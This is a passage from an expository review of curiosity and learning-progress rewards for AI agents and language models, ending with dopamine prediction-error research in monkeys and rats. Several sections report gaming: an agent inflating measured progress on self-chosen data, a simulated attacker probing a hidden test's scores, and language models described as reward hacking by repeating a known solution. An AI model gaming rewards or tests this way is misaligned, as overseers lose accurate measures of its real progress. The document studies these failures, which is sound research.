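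A more serious failure occurs when the agent earns reward for progress on data it has chosen itself. It can practise something easy that is not on the test while its performance on everything else gets worse. In the experiment, progress was about 29 or 30 on the agent's own data but between 0.72 and 0.74 on the hidden test, an overstatement by a factor of about 40. In the setting with the most biased choice of data, performance on the hidden test fell slightly.

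This also affects Schmidhuber's original rule, because the rule compares the old and new models on a history of experiences that the agent chose. Testing both models on the same history prevents some false progress, but the history keeps changing as the agent acts, so the rewards don't necessarily cancel out over time.

The test also stops being useful if the agent trains on it. With a test of only 24 questions, training on the answers produced an apparent improvement of 2.39, while the loss on fresh questions got worse by 1.50.

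Keeping the questions secret isn't always enough, because the scores can reveal them. Mittal and Gupta simulated an attacker that saw only its score and could try 8,000 changes against a test of 200 questions. By keeping the changes that raised its score, it pushed its apparent progress 3.24 above its real progress, when the permitted error was 1.64. It succeeded in all 20 runs. Scoring each attempt on a fresh subset of the questions reduced the excess to 1.37, and rounding the scores removed it, although rounding also hides small real improvements. The attack failed in every run when the test had at least 3,200 questions.

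Even a perfectly protected test measures predicted probabilities, which can improve without the model getting more answers right. In another experiment, Mittal and Gupta rescaled a model's confidence, which changed its loss but not its accuracy. An agent can therefore receive a reward based on loss for becoming better calibrated, when the designers hoped it would learn something about the task.

### A small gain over no curiosity

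The theorem limits how far the reward can exceed real improvement, but it doesn't show that an agent with this reward learns faster. To test this, Mittal and Gupta compared rewards on coloured-grid puzzles, in which a model must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. They used 24 families of learnable puzzles and 8 of pure noise. A scheduling algorithm chose which family to train on next, favouring those that had earned more reward. Changing only the reward, they measured accuracy on the active cells of the hidden test grids. Each figure is an average over 20 runs of 5,000 training steps.

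| Reward or rule for choosing puzzles | Accuracy | Share of training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Only learnable puzzles, known in advance | 0.391 | 0% |
| Progress on the hidden test | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Uniform random choice | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Intrinsic curiosity module | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

The agent rewarded for prediction error spent half its training on noise, and the agent rewarded for progress beat it in every run. But choosing puzzles at random also beat the prediction-error agent, and the progress agent improved on random choice by only 0.011 on the hidden test. A quarter of the puzzle families were noise, and the progress agent avoided them only slightly better than chance. The intrinsic curiosity module avoided more of the noise than the progress agent but had lower accuracy.

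The experiment left little room for a larger gain, since even a scheduler that knew which puzzles were learnable scored only 0.015 more than random choice. Curiosity would matter more in a world where nearly everything is noise, or where an agent has to learn some skills before it can reach others, but these small grid tasks don't test either case. The theoretical result is better supported, because Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, checked the core of the proof.

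### Learning progress inside a context window

Measuring progress usually means training the model on each new observation to see what changes, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. A language model can also learn from examples in its input without changing its weights, called in-context learning. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, investigated whether this faster kind of learning could provide the reward.

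A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to predict what happens in many randomly generated environments, and its weights are then frozen. A separate policy explores a new environment. To score one observation, the Transformer predicts everything that came later, first with the observation in its input and then with the observation masked. The reward is the total improvement in the predictions due to the observation, measured in bits. If an observation raises the probability of each of the next three results from 0.25 to 0.5, each prediction improves by one bit, and the reward is 3.

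Ideally, this reward would equal the information gain, which is how much an observation reveals about the environment's hidden rules. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from a finite number of such predictions can match the information gain in every environment where each state leads by chance to the next. For example, an agent might already know exactly how a boat drifts in the wind. Seeing where the boat is now still helps it predict where the boat will be a moment later, so the observation earns a reward even though the agent has learned nothing new about boats or wind. The traditional measure of learning progress requires the model to predict an event again after learning from it, which an in-context learner generally cannot do.

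The method does work when each trial is a separate experiment. In Mastermind, where a player tries to guess a secret code of coloured pegs, the feedback depends only on the current guess and the code, so earlier guesses don't distort the measurement. The reward then approaches the true information gain as the number of later observations grows.

The researchers tested this with Mastermind, with a game called Alchemy in which the agent applies potions to stones to learn how each potion changes them, and with a task of estimating an unknown mathematical function from noisy measurements. In ordinary Mastermind, the agent rewarded for surprise did about as well as the agents rewarded for progress, and all of them did almost as well as an agent trained directly on the task. The researchers then made the feedback partly random whenever the agent guessed one particular colour. With this change,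 the agent rewarded for surprise did worse than random guessing, while the agents rewarded for progress still did well. The results followed the same pattern in the other two tasks when they contained noise.

The researchers trained these Transformers only on the kind of environment they used for testing. There is less reason to trust a general language model's estimates of its own progress, because its probabilities are often poorly calibrated. Elmoznino and colleagues also point out that further examples help less as the input gets longer, and that a model trained on random exploration may predict badly once a policy starts to explore well. They leave the use of general language models to future work.

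### What language models choose to learn

Some systems for open-ended learning ask a language model which task would be interesting to try next, instead of calculating learning progress. This assumes that the model has learned from human writing what is worth learning. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of five models with those of 175 people.

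The players had to discover recipes for six potions. On each of 144 turns they chose a potion, tried a sequence of two or four ingredients, and learned whether it had worked. Some recipes contained clues to others. Afterwards they took a test on all six potions. Nobody had told the human players about the test or offered them anything for learning the recipes, so any effort to learn all six was largely their own idea. Each model played a text version 50 times.

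| Player | Correct while choosing freely | Correct on the surprise test | Chose the same potion again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% |

People tended to work out one recipe after another and then practise them in turn. GPT-5 usually found an easy recipe and repeated it. Its median test score was 17%, about what a player who knew one of the six recipes would get. Claude also repeated its choices, but rarely found a recipe that worked. Centaur, which its developers had trained on data from psychology experiments to behave like a person, changed potions more often than people did but learned little.

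Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen as reward hacking, since the models exploited a known solution to keep getting positive feedback. The description is debatable, because the game didn't require players to learn every recipe. But a reward for learning progress would encourage the opposite behaviour, because repeating a recipe the player has already mastered brings no improvement and so would earn no reward.

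The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which might have explained the result, but prompting it to reason step by step raised its test score only to 32%, and it repeated its previous choice even more often. Telling the models to act like the human participants made little difference, as did replacing the potions and ingredients with invented words, apart from some changes in individual scores. The models date from 2025, but another test of GPT-5.4, which played the same on-screen version as the people, led to the same overall conclusion.

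Gemini was an exception. It repeated potions about as often as people did and learned almost every recipe, though its 50 runs varied much less than the 175 people did. So a language model can explore well without an explicit reward for progress, but designers who use a language model to choose a system's learning goals can't assume that it will. Molinaro and colleagues tested the models as their developers had released them, so the results don't show what any of these models would choose after training with a reward for progress.

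## Rewarding language models for the links they make

Players of the potion game found out at once whether a recipe worked, but a sentence linking two ideas gets no such feedback. Anyone who wants to reward a language model for its links must first decide how to score them. Researchers have tried several scores, using some to train the model and others only to choose which ideas a program keeps or which one it tests next.

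| What the model produces | Where the score comes from | What the score changes |
|---|---|---|
| A story, program or chart | A language model with a checklist for associations | The model's weights |
| A link between two stored facts | A language model acting as critic | The store of facts |
| A thought written before the next word of a document | The probability the model gives to the word that really follows | The model's weights |
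| A hypothesis about a dataset | How far an experiment shifts the model's answers | Which hypothesis the program tests next |

### Grading associations

The psychologist Sarnoff Mednick held that less creative people have a few dominant associations with each idea, while creative people have associations of more even strength, which lets them reach more distant ideas. In *Training Emergent Joint Associations*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning could push a language model in that direction.

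Their grader is itself a language model working through a checklist. It treats each association in an output as a small idea and scores the output on four measures from research on human creativity:

- novelty, or how rarely the linked concepts go together
- fluency, the number of distinct associations
- flexibility, the range of subjects they come from
- elaboration, the detail in which the output develops them

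A program combines the scores into one reward, and a policy-gradient algorithm makes higher-scoring outputs more probable. Training ran for 100 iterations of 32 outputs each, or 3,200 outputs per model, and took about two and a half hours on eight graphics processors.

The researchers then compared each trained model with its original version on writing stories, writing code and drawing charts. Two of the paper's tables give different figures for code, and in some cases for charts, hence the pairs:

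| Model | Stories | Code | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-13B | +13.4% | +7.2% or +6.3% | +10.2% or +10.0% |
| Deepseek-distill-7B | +12.1% | +8.3% or +7.9% | +9.5% |
| Phi-3.5-instruct | +9.8% | −1.5% or −1.2% | +8.7% or +8.5% |

The code results are the easiest to trust, because test cases show whether a program works. Two models improved and one got slightly worse. Singh and colleagues suggest that a reward for unusual associations can conflict with the precision that programming needs.

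For stories and charts, a language model did both the grading during training and the final evaluation. If both reward the same surface features, such as a dense run of metaphors, the trained model can score higher on both without writing better stories. The paper itself raises this circularity.

The researchers had people annotate 50 samples and refined the grader's checklists to match their judgements. On a sample of stories, the reward correlated with human creativity ratings at about 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is a strong correlation, but it leaves about 40% of the variation in the human ratings unexplained. Training also pushes a model towards whatever outputs score highest, and people may disagree with the grader about some of them.

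It is also unclear how much of the gains came from the associations. The same amount of training on another grade, such as one for general quality, might have helped as much, but the experiment did not include that comparison. The setup also lists two small OpenAI models, but the results give no figures for them. None of the four measures tests whether an association is true, which would matter a great deal in a scientific hypothesis, though perhaps not in a story.

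### The daydreaming loop

Singh and colleagues rewarded associations in answers to prompts. A language model does nothing between prompts, and the essayist Gwern proposes in *LLM Daydreaming* that it should look for links then too. He argues that people do this all the time, as when a pun or a solution comes to mind while they are thinking about something else. He connects this with the default mode network, a group of brain regions that is active when a person isn't concentrating.

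His loop has four steps:

1. A program draws two stored facts at random.
2. A language model looks for a non-obvious link between them.
3. A critic, which can be the same kind of model with a different prompt, scores the link from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best links to the store, where later rounds can draw them.

The proposal relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce, just as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to make one up. The loop is unlikely to run short of material. A store of 1,000 facts contains 499,500 pairs, and adding one idea creates another 1,000 pairs. Gwern thinks pairs are usually enough, since a link that survives can later be combined with a third fact.

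In this basic form, the critic's score changes only the store. The model is not trained, so it gets no better at spotting links however many rounds it runs, although it has more ideas to draw on. Gwern mentions a version that would train the model on links labelled as interesting or uninteresting, then ask it for interesting ones.

The loop is expensive because almost none of the pairs yield a useful idea. Gwern guesses that daydreaming could cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, a rough upper bound based on people rather than any experiment. He expects few users to pay that much for an occasional insight, but the expense might still be worthwhile if developers trained cheaper models on the best ideas.

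He also calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and asks whether an outside judge should review links before the program saves them. If the critic scores a certain kind of nonsense too highly, a generator that makes enough attempts will produce it. The program then saves that nonsense and uses it to generate more.

In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, the software engineer Goedecke describes trying to build something similar with models current in 2025. Even getting random facts was difficult, because a model asked repeatedly for one kept giving the same small set. He instead requested twenty facts at a time about one discipline after another and pasted the answers into a file. The links the models proposed between facts were often vague. Given fungal networks and touch screens, a model might propose touch screens that "leverage the networked nature of mycelium",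 with no workable account of what that would mean.

Restricting the facts to mechanisms and giving the system a specific problem to solve helped Goedecke get a few ideas that were new to him and seemed promising. He chose a problem he knew well because he often couldn't tell whether an idea in an unfamiliar field was any good.

This is one person's impression of his own prototype, and he gives no count of good and bad ideas. Still, the changes that helped removed much of what made the proposal distinctive. They gave the search a goal and replaced the critic with a human expert.

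Gwern started from the claim that language models had "yet to produce a genuine breakthrough", despite all their knowledge. That claim was about the models of the time and may not hold for newer ones. Breakthroughs are easiest to verify in mathematics, where a program can check a formal proof line by line, but the critic in Gwern's proposal would have to judge most ideas from their wording.

### Thoughts that help predict the next words

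A document makes it easy to test a model's thoughts, because the words that come next are already in the text. If a thought makes those words easier to predict, it probably contains something relevant.

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, were early to turn this into a reward. Their model writes several short thoughts after each word of a document, then predicts the next few words with the help of each thought. The reward compares the thoughts with one another:

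reward = log P(following words, with this thought) − log (average P across the thoughts)

Training makes thoughts more probable when they help the model predict the text that follows. In one case, a sentence about magnesium nitride had reached the words "can be" when the model wrote a thought recalling that the reaction that produces it starts with magnesium. This association between concepts made the next words, "formed by heating the metal", easier to predict, and those words confirmed it.

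The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on web pages about mathematics. Without practice on the test questions, the model improved from 5.9% to 10.9% accuracy on school mathematics problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on common-sense questions. Training on general web text produced smaller gains (to 8.1% and 42.6%). On average, the thoughts did little to improve word prediction. They helped mainly with difficult words, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof.

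Writing thoughts after every word takes a lot of computation. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tries to avoid this by training in stages that end with the model returning to ordinary prediction, without writing thoughts.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a project led by the chip company NVIDIA, applied a similar reward to the last phase of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. For one word in each document, the model writes a thought and then predicts the word. The reward is a log-likelihood ratio:

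reward = log P(next word | text so far, thought) − log P₀(next word | text so far)

P₀ comes from a copy of the model that predicts the next word without first generating a thought. After each update, the copy moves 0.1% of the way towards the model. The reward is positive when the thought raises the probability of the real next word above the probability the copy gave it.

Suppose a document describes the playroom, and the next words are "She pressed the blue block and heard the music". With no thought included, the copy gives "music" a probability of 0.2. A thought that the blue block turns the music on raises the probability to 0.8, so its reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A thought about the ball lowers the probability to 0.1, so its reward is ln(0.1/0.2), or about −0.69.

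The training procedure doesn't use these rewards directly. It samples a group of G thoughts for the same word and gives each an advantage:

advantage = G/(G − 1) × (reward − average reward of the group)

With only these two thoughts, the average is about 0.35, and the advantages are +2.08 and −2.08. The update makes the words of the first thought more probable and those of the second less probable. It trains the model only on these words and doesn't separately train it to predict "music".

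The copy's prediction cancels out in this step because it is the same for every thought in the group. If the copy had given "music" a probability of 0.9, both rewards would have been negative (−0.12 and −2.20), but the advantages would still have been +2.08 and −2.08. A thought that is worse than no thought can therefore become more probable if the other thoughts are worse still. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say the copy's slow updating protects against reward hacking, but as the equations stand, it has no effect on the model's update.

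The averages over the paper's mathematics and science benchmarks show a clear improvement. In the table, "later training" means practice on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check:

| Model and type of pretraining | Average score | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with rewarded thoughts | 36.0 | 42.5 |
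| Nemotron-Nano-12B, ordinary | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B, with rewarded thoughts | 61.3 | 68.1 |

In these figures the lead shrinks with later training, from 5.2 points to 2.6 for the smaller model and from 18.5 to 2.8 for the larger one, although the paper says that the gains compound. Later training would apparently have provided much of the early gain anyway. Some of the scores behind these averages also fell. Before later training, the larger model's score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, dropped from 70.6 to 57.2.

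Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the result. In the researchers' chosen settings, the model writes 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) each for every token it is rewarded on. To match this computation, the researchers gave ordinary pretraining about 35 times as much text. The model with rewarded thoughts still averaged 43.4, against 38.0 for the model with ordinary pretraining.

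A simpler method, *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), rewards the model only if it predicts the next token correctly. A thought that raises the probability of the right word from 0.05 to 0.3 can earn nothing, because the model may still choose another word. Hatamizadeh and colleagues, who developed the log-likelihood reward, compared it with this method. Their reward led to a higher average, 43.4 against 41.7 with the same amount of input text and 42.9 against 35.7 with the same amount of computation.

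Both rewards check a thought against a document rather than against the world. If a web page contains the false claim that the bell starts the music, a thought that anticipates the mistake earns the reward. A model can also earn it by guessing the phrasing. Zelikman and colleagues found that some of the most useful thoughts were nearly continuations of the sentence, as when "the more difficult" helped to predict "trickiest". And a thought can improve a prediction without accurately describing how the model reached it, which matters when designers reward visible reasoning.

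### Hypotheses that shift the model's beliefs

An experiment can give an answer that no document contains. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, developed with the Allen Institute for AI, that receives a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes hypotheses about the data, and other copies of the model write and run code to test them. The system favours lines of enquiry in which the results change the model's assessment of a hypothesis.

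It measures the model's belief by asking the same question repeatedly. Before the test, it asks n times whether the hypothesis is true. Afterwards it shows the model the results and asks another n times. If k of the first answers are yes and m of the second, then

belief before = (1 + k) / (2 + n)

belief after = (1 + k + m) / (2 + 2n)

These are the averages of two Beta distributions, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. The Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the later distribution from the earlier one, which measures how much the whole distribution has changed. The system counts a surprise only if the average also crosses 0.5, which means the model's leaning has reversed.

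Suppose the model answers yes 8 times out of 10 before the test and once out of 10 afterwards. Its belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45, the divergence is about 2.4, and the hypothesis counts as a surprise. If the model instead answers yes 3 times out of 10 after the test, its belief falls only to 0.55, because the first ten answers still weigh as much as the last ten, and the hypothesis doesn't count as a surprise.

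Each surprise counts as 1 in a tree search, where each hypothesis grows out of earlier ones. The search chooses the branch with the highest value of

share of surprises in the branch + C × √(2 ln(visits to parent) / visits to branch)

where C sets the strength of exploration. The second term resembles the visit-count bonuses for game-playing agents. Take C = 1 and a parent with 100 visits. A branch with 16 surprises in 64 visits scores 0.25 + 0.38 = 0.63, while one with 2 surprises in 16 visits scores 0.13 + 0.76, or about 0.88. The search picks the second branch because it has explored it less.

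The reward steers the search without changing the model's weights. If somebody later asks the model about the same hypothesis without showing it the results, it will give the same answers as before. Developers could use the score to train a model, but this system doesn't.

Agarwal and colleagues ran it on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with a limit of 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprises than other ways of searching and did best on 17 of the datasets. For four of the datasets, three people with graduate degrees in science or engineering judged each hypothesis, and they found 67% of those from the Bayesian-surprise search surprising. When the search instead used the model's direct rating of how surprising, interesting or useful a hypothesis was, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21% respectively.

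This is good evidence that a measured change of belief is a better guide to human surprise than a model's opinion, but weaker evidence of scientific value. People rated the hypotheses about equally interesting (0.73 to 0.76) and useful (0.78 to 0.80) whichever reward had guided the search. Agarwal and colleagues take this to mean that people's ideas of interest and usefulness are too vague to measure well. A simpler reading is that searching for surprise made the hypotheses more surprising but not much more interesting or useful.

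Some of the surprises may also be due to chance. If 500 hypotheses about a dataset were all false and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 25 would still appear to be true. A false positive is especially likely to surprise a model that had correctly doubted the hypothesis. Annotators checked 175 of the experiments and judged about 98% of them valid and correctly carried out, but a valid test can still produce a chance result. The surprises therefore need to be checked on new data before anyone calls them discoveries.

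The system could also count variations on one finding as several surprises, because it measured the model's belief before each test as if the model had never seen the earlier results. The group identified this problem in a later paper, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), and asked experts to reconsider surprising hypotheses in light of the most similar earlier findings. The experts judged that those findings already gave a good indication of the answer for 13 of 44 hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

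The paper's remedy is to show the model the 25 most similar findings before asking for its initial belief. The paper also uses a simpler measure than before, counting a shift of at least 0.3 as a surprise. If the model's initial belief is 0.3 and its final belief is 0.9, the shift of 0.6 counts. If earlier findings have already raised the initial belief to 0.7, the shift is only 0.2 and does not count.

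With this correction, the average number of surprises in a run fell by 37%, from about 85 to 53. The paper calls the eliminated surprises spurious, but 37% is a net figure. The earlier findings removed about 54% of the original surprises and created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, some of them presumably because the retrieved findings were misleading.

Using the corrected score as the reward barely changed how many genuine surprises the search found. The system learns a hypothesis's score only after testing it, and it had been choosing at random among the untested candidates in a branch. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed how it chooses. The new version skips a candidate if earlier findings already shift the model's belief in it by more than 0.2. It also removes near-duplicates and picks the candidate least similar to those it has tested. Over 500 experiments, this produced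 about 41 more surprises than the original search, a gain of 31%. Removing duplicates alone accounted for about half of the gain. The comparison measures surprise by the model's beliefs, so it does not show whether experts would find the additional results surprising.

### When a search counts as curiosity

AutoDiscovery tests hypotheses on data that people have already collected. In *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025), an agent collects its own evidence in a small text-based game. Nobody tells the system the game's rules: water makes a seed grow into a plant, a grown plant feeds a young small herbivore, and two grown plants feed a young big one.

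The work is divided among three parts. One language model predicts what each action will do, with a list of hypotheses in its prompt. A second revises the list, usually keeping a revision if it makes the latest observations more probable. The third part is an explorer, a small neural network that learns by reinforcement where to look for events the hypotheses predict badly. Its reward for an event is

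reward = −log P(what happened | situation, action, hypotheses)

An event with a predicted probability of 0.05 gives a reward of about 3.0, and one with a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Only the explorer's weights change, not the language models'. The system records what it has learned in the written hypotheses.

Levy and colleagues compared this prediction-error reward with rewards based on learning progress. The figures are the share of test events for which the true outcome was among the model's three most probable predictions:

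| Explorer | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a big herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hypotheses | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random actions | 18% | 0% | 4% |
| Prediction error | 74% | 2% | 29% |
| Learning progress | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Learning progress within groups of similar events | 40% | 2% | 8% |

Learning progress did badly here, although it is supposed to be the more robust reward. The researchers say that progress on a single event is hard to estimate, and grouping similar events by hand helped. They also used the absolute size of the change in log-probability, so the explorer was rewarded whether predictions improved or got worse, whereas Mittal and Gupta's signed reward would have penalised it when they got worse.

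The game also suited prediction error as a reward. It had nothing like a noisy television, and its more complicated events took longer sentences to describe, which made them harder for a language model to predict. The reward therefore led the explorer towards the events the researchers cared about. Levy and colleagues don't expect this in more complex environments.

When the wording of the game's descriptions changed, the hypotheses no longer helped at all with growing plants or animals. Many of them contained copied examples instead of general rules. A model trained directly on the same events did somewhat better with the new wording, though it also lost most of its accuracy on plants and small herbivores. The system had learned to predict the original game without finding rules that carried over to the new wording.

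Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that researchers use the word "curiosity" too loosely for language models. Schmidhuber is one of the paper's authors. Generating more varied answers, they say, only draws different samples from a model that stays the same. They would call an agent curious if it

- predicts how its environment will respond to its actions,
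- improves those predictions using what it observes during the current task,
- chooses actions because it expects to learn from them, and
- keeps what it has learned after the text in its context window has gone.

An open-ended curious agent would also have to choose for itself what to investigate.

Their example is an agent studying a new material. It could generate many hypotheses and test them in any order, adding each failure to its notes. A curious agent would instead work out what each hypothesis predicts and run the experiment that best distinguishes between them. Both agents interact with the world, but only the curious one uses its predictions to decide what to do next.

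By this standard, a bonus for text to which the model assigns low probability doesn't count as curiosity, because it measures the model's output rather than the world's response. The same would apply to Singh and colleagues' reward for associations. A thought that helps to predict a document doesn't meet the standard either, since nothing the model writes can change the text that comes next.

Amayuelas and colleagues say *WorldLLM* meets all four conditions and treat *AutoDiscovery* as an example of the same loop, though it keeps its results in a search tree instead of an updated model. Including *AutoDiscovery* seems generous, because the original system used earlier results to propose new hypotheses but measured surprise against the model's unchanged beliefs. The version that also measures surprise against earlier findings fits better. Neither system is fully open-ended, since people supply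 the game or the dataset.

One objection is that in-context learning already improves a language model's predictions as observations accumulate. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can satisfy the first two conditions, but reply that the model usually still chooses actions to complete the task rather than to learn, and that the improvement is lost when the text that produced it leaves the context.

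Part of this dispute is about terminology, since a system that merely samples widely can still find something valuable, whatever it is called. But researchers could also test whether a system meets the conditions. For example, they could let an agent explore, clear its context window and measure its predictions on events it hasn't seen. If it has learned something lasting, its predictions should still be better than before it explored, as long as it keeps its notes or updated weights. If the researchers erase those too, the advantage should disappear.

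## How dopamine teaches

Experience changes an animal's brain mainly by changing the connections between its neurons, and dopamine helps determine which connections change. Dopamine is a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release over wide areas of the brain. In the standard theory, it corresponds to a quantity in AI learning algorithms other than the reward, although people often describe it as the brain's reward.

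### Juice, a light and a missing drop

In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded the activity of single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then got a drop of fruit juice. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, describe what most of the neurons did:

- Before training, they fired a short burst just after the juice arrived.
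- After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice.
- If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment when the juice was due.

The drop is hard to explain if the neurons simply respond to pleasant things, because nothing happened at that moment. Something in the brain must have predicted when the juice would come.

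Schultz and colleagues explained all this with temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced to psychology and biology in the early 1980s. At every moment, the learner estimates a value, V, which is the discounted sum of the rewards it expects from then on. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward that has just arrived and γ is the discount factor. A positive error means that things have turned out better than the learner expected. The learner then raises V(now) by a fraction of the error, so that it expects more the next time.

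Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and the learner corrects half of each error. Nothing predicts the light, so the value just before it stays at about 0.

| Trial | Value of the light | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.68 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
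| After long training | 1 | 0.9 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| After long training, no juice | 1 | 0.9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The errors match the burst at unexpected juice, the later burst at the light and the dip when the juice is missing.

The table treats the wait between light and juice as a single step. The 1997 model divides it into many short steps, each with its own value, so it can correctly predict when the dip occurs. Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain might keep track of time like this. Critics of the theory later focused on the assumption that it does.

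With this method, a learner doesn't need to wait for the final outcome, because a rise in value from one moment to the next is already informative. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) explains that this lets the learner use its own estimates to connect events far apart in time.

Blocking is a stricter test of the theory. If a light already predicts food and a sound then accompanies the light, an animal learns nothing about the sound, because the food causes no prediction error. Consistent with this, *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that dopamine neurons did not respond when no reward followed the blocked cue, but fired when one did.

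### Where the reward comes from

In this account, dopamine carries the error δ rather than the reward r. In the table, the same drop of juice produces an error of 1 on the first trial and 0 after training. The trained monkey gets as much reward as before, but its dopamine neurons no longer respond when the juice arrives. The error can also be nonzero when the reward is 0. It is 0.9 when the light comes on and −1 when the juice is missing.

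People who speak of "a dopamine reward for AI" are confusing the reward, r, with the prediction error, δ. Many training programs already compute something like δ. For instance, the update for the three candidate associations in the playroom example used the difference between the reward and the average reward. A designer who wants a system to value its own discoveries has to change r, and the algorithm will then compute the errors as usual.

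In an animal, r depends on the body and its needs. Mice like sugar without any training, and the same food can be worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. In their 1997 model, Schultz and colleagues assume that information about reward reaches the dopamine neurons from elsewhere in the brain, and that these neurons combine it with the change in predicted value. They note that "design goals" determine the equivalent of reward in engineered systems. For a language model, the grader supplies the reward.

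A curious agent has two kinds of error that are easy to confuse. In the intrinsic curiosity module, the forward model's error is the reward, and the learning algorithm then calculates δ, the difference between that reward and what the agent expected. If the agent receives 0.125 for a surprising screen when it expected 0.1, and expects no further reward, δ is 0.025. If it expected 0.2, δ is −0.075, and the agent becomes less likely to repeat the action even though the screen surprised it.

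Dopamine bursts also carry little detail about the reward. The neurons fired the same way for a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues warned that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty, so other parts of the brain presumably identify the reward.

### Linking neutral events

Animals can learn links between neutral events without any reward, much as the playroom learner could connect a switch with a light. If dopamine signals only errors about reward, it should play no part in this learning. Psychologists test for such links with sensory preconditioning. An animal repeatedly hears a tone and then sees a light, without any reward. Later, the light comes before food. If the animal then looks for food when it hears the tone, it must have linked the tone with the light, because the tone never came with food.

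In 2017, neuroscientists at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse and several universities combined this procedure with blocking. They used rats whose dopamine neurons they could switch on by shining light through an optical fibre. The experiment had four stages:

1. Cue A came before cue X until the rats had learned that A predicted X.
2. A came together with a new cue, C or D, and X followed. Since A already predicted X, the rats should have learned nothing about C or D. On trials with C, the researchers activated the dopamine neurons for two seconds as X began. On trials with D, they waited until two or three minutes after X had ended.
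3. X came before sugar pellets, without A, C or D.
4. The researchers presented C and D alone and counted how often the rats checked the food cup.

The 18 rats with light-sensitive neurons checked the cup more often for C than for D. The 19 control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the light, showed no such difference. The extra dopamine had apparently undone the blocking and let the rats learn that C led to X.

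Another explanation is that the burst at X simply made C seem valuable. Value in this sense is a single number, with no information about sugar pellets. To separate the two explanations, the researchers injected ten of the rats with a drug that causes nausea. Five received it straight after eating pellets, and five with about six hours between the pellets and the injection. The rats that had come to associate the pellets with nausea checked the cup less often when they heard or saw C. Their response must have depended on a prediction of the pellets, which a stored value for C could not provide.

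The group also tested whether such cues have value of their own by seeing whether rats would work to obtain them. *Preconditioned cues have no value* (Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum, 2017) found that rats would work for a cue paired directly with reward but not for a preconditioned cue. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) found that rats also would not work for a cue they had learned about with the help of artificial dopamine bursts.

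In a second experiment, the 2017 group switched dopamine neurons off for two and a half seconds as one neutral cue ended and the next began. The rats later looked for food less often after the first of these cues than after a cue from a pair they had learned without this interruption. This suggests that dopamine normally helps rats learn such pairings, though switching many neurons on or off together is unnatural. The artificial bursts also lasted longer than natural ones, and dopamine neurons respond more weakly to neutral cues than to unexpected rewards.

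*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) addressed part of this concern by recording dopamine instead of controlling it. In two regions of the rat brain, dopamine release tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward. Recordings can't show that the dopamine caused the learning, but together with the 2017 experiments they are good evidence that the signal covers more than reward.

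The standard theory could accommodate this if dopamine neurons signal prediction errors about many features of an event, including its reward. They would then respond to an unexpected sound for much the same reason they respond to unexpected juice. That still wouldn't make dopamine a reward for forming associations. In these experiments it helped the rats learn a link, but nothing suggests that they found the link rewarding.

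### Looking back from the reward

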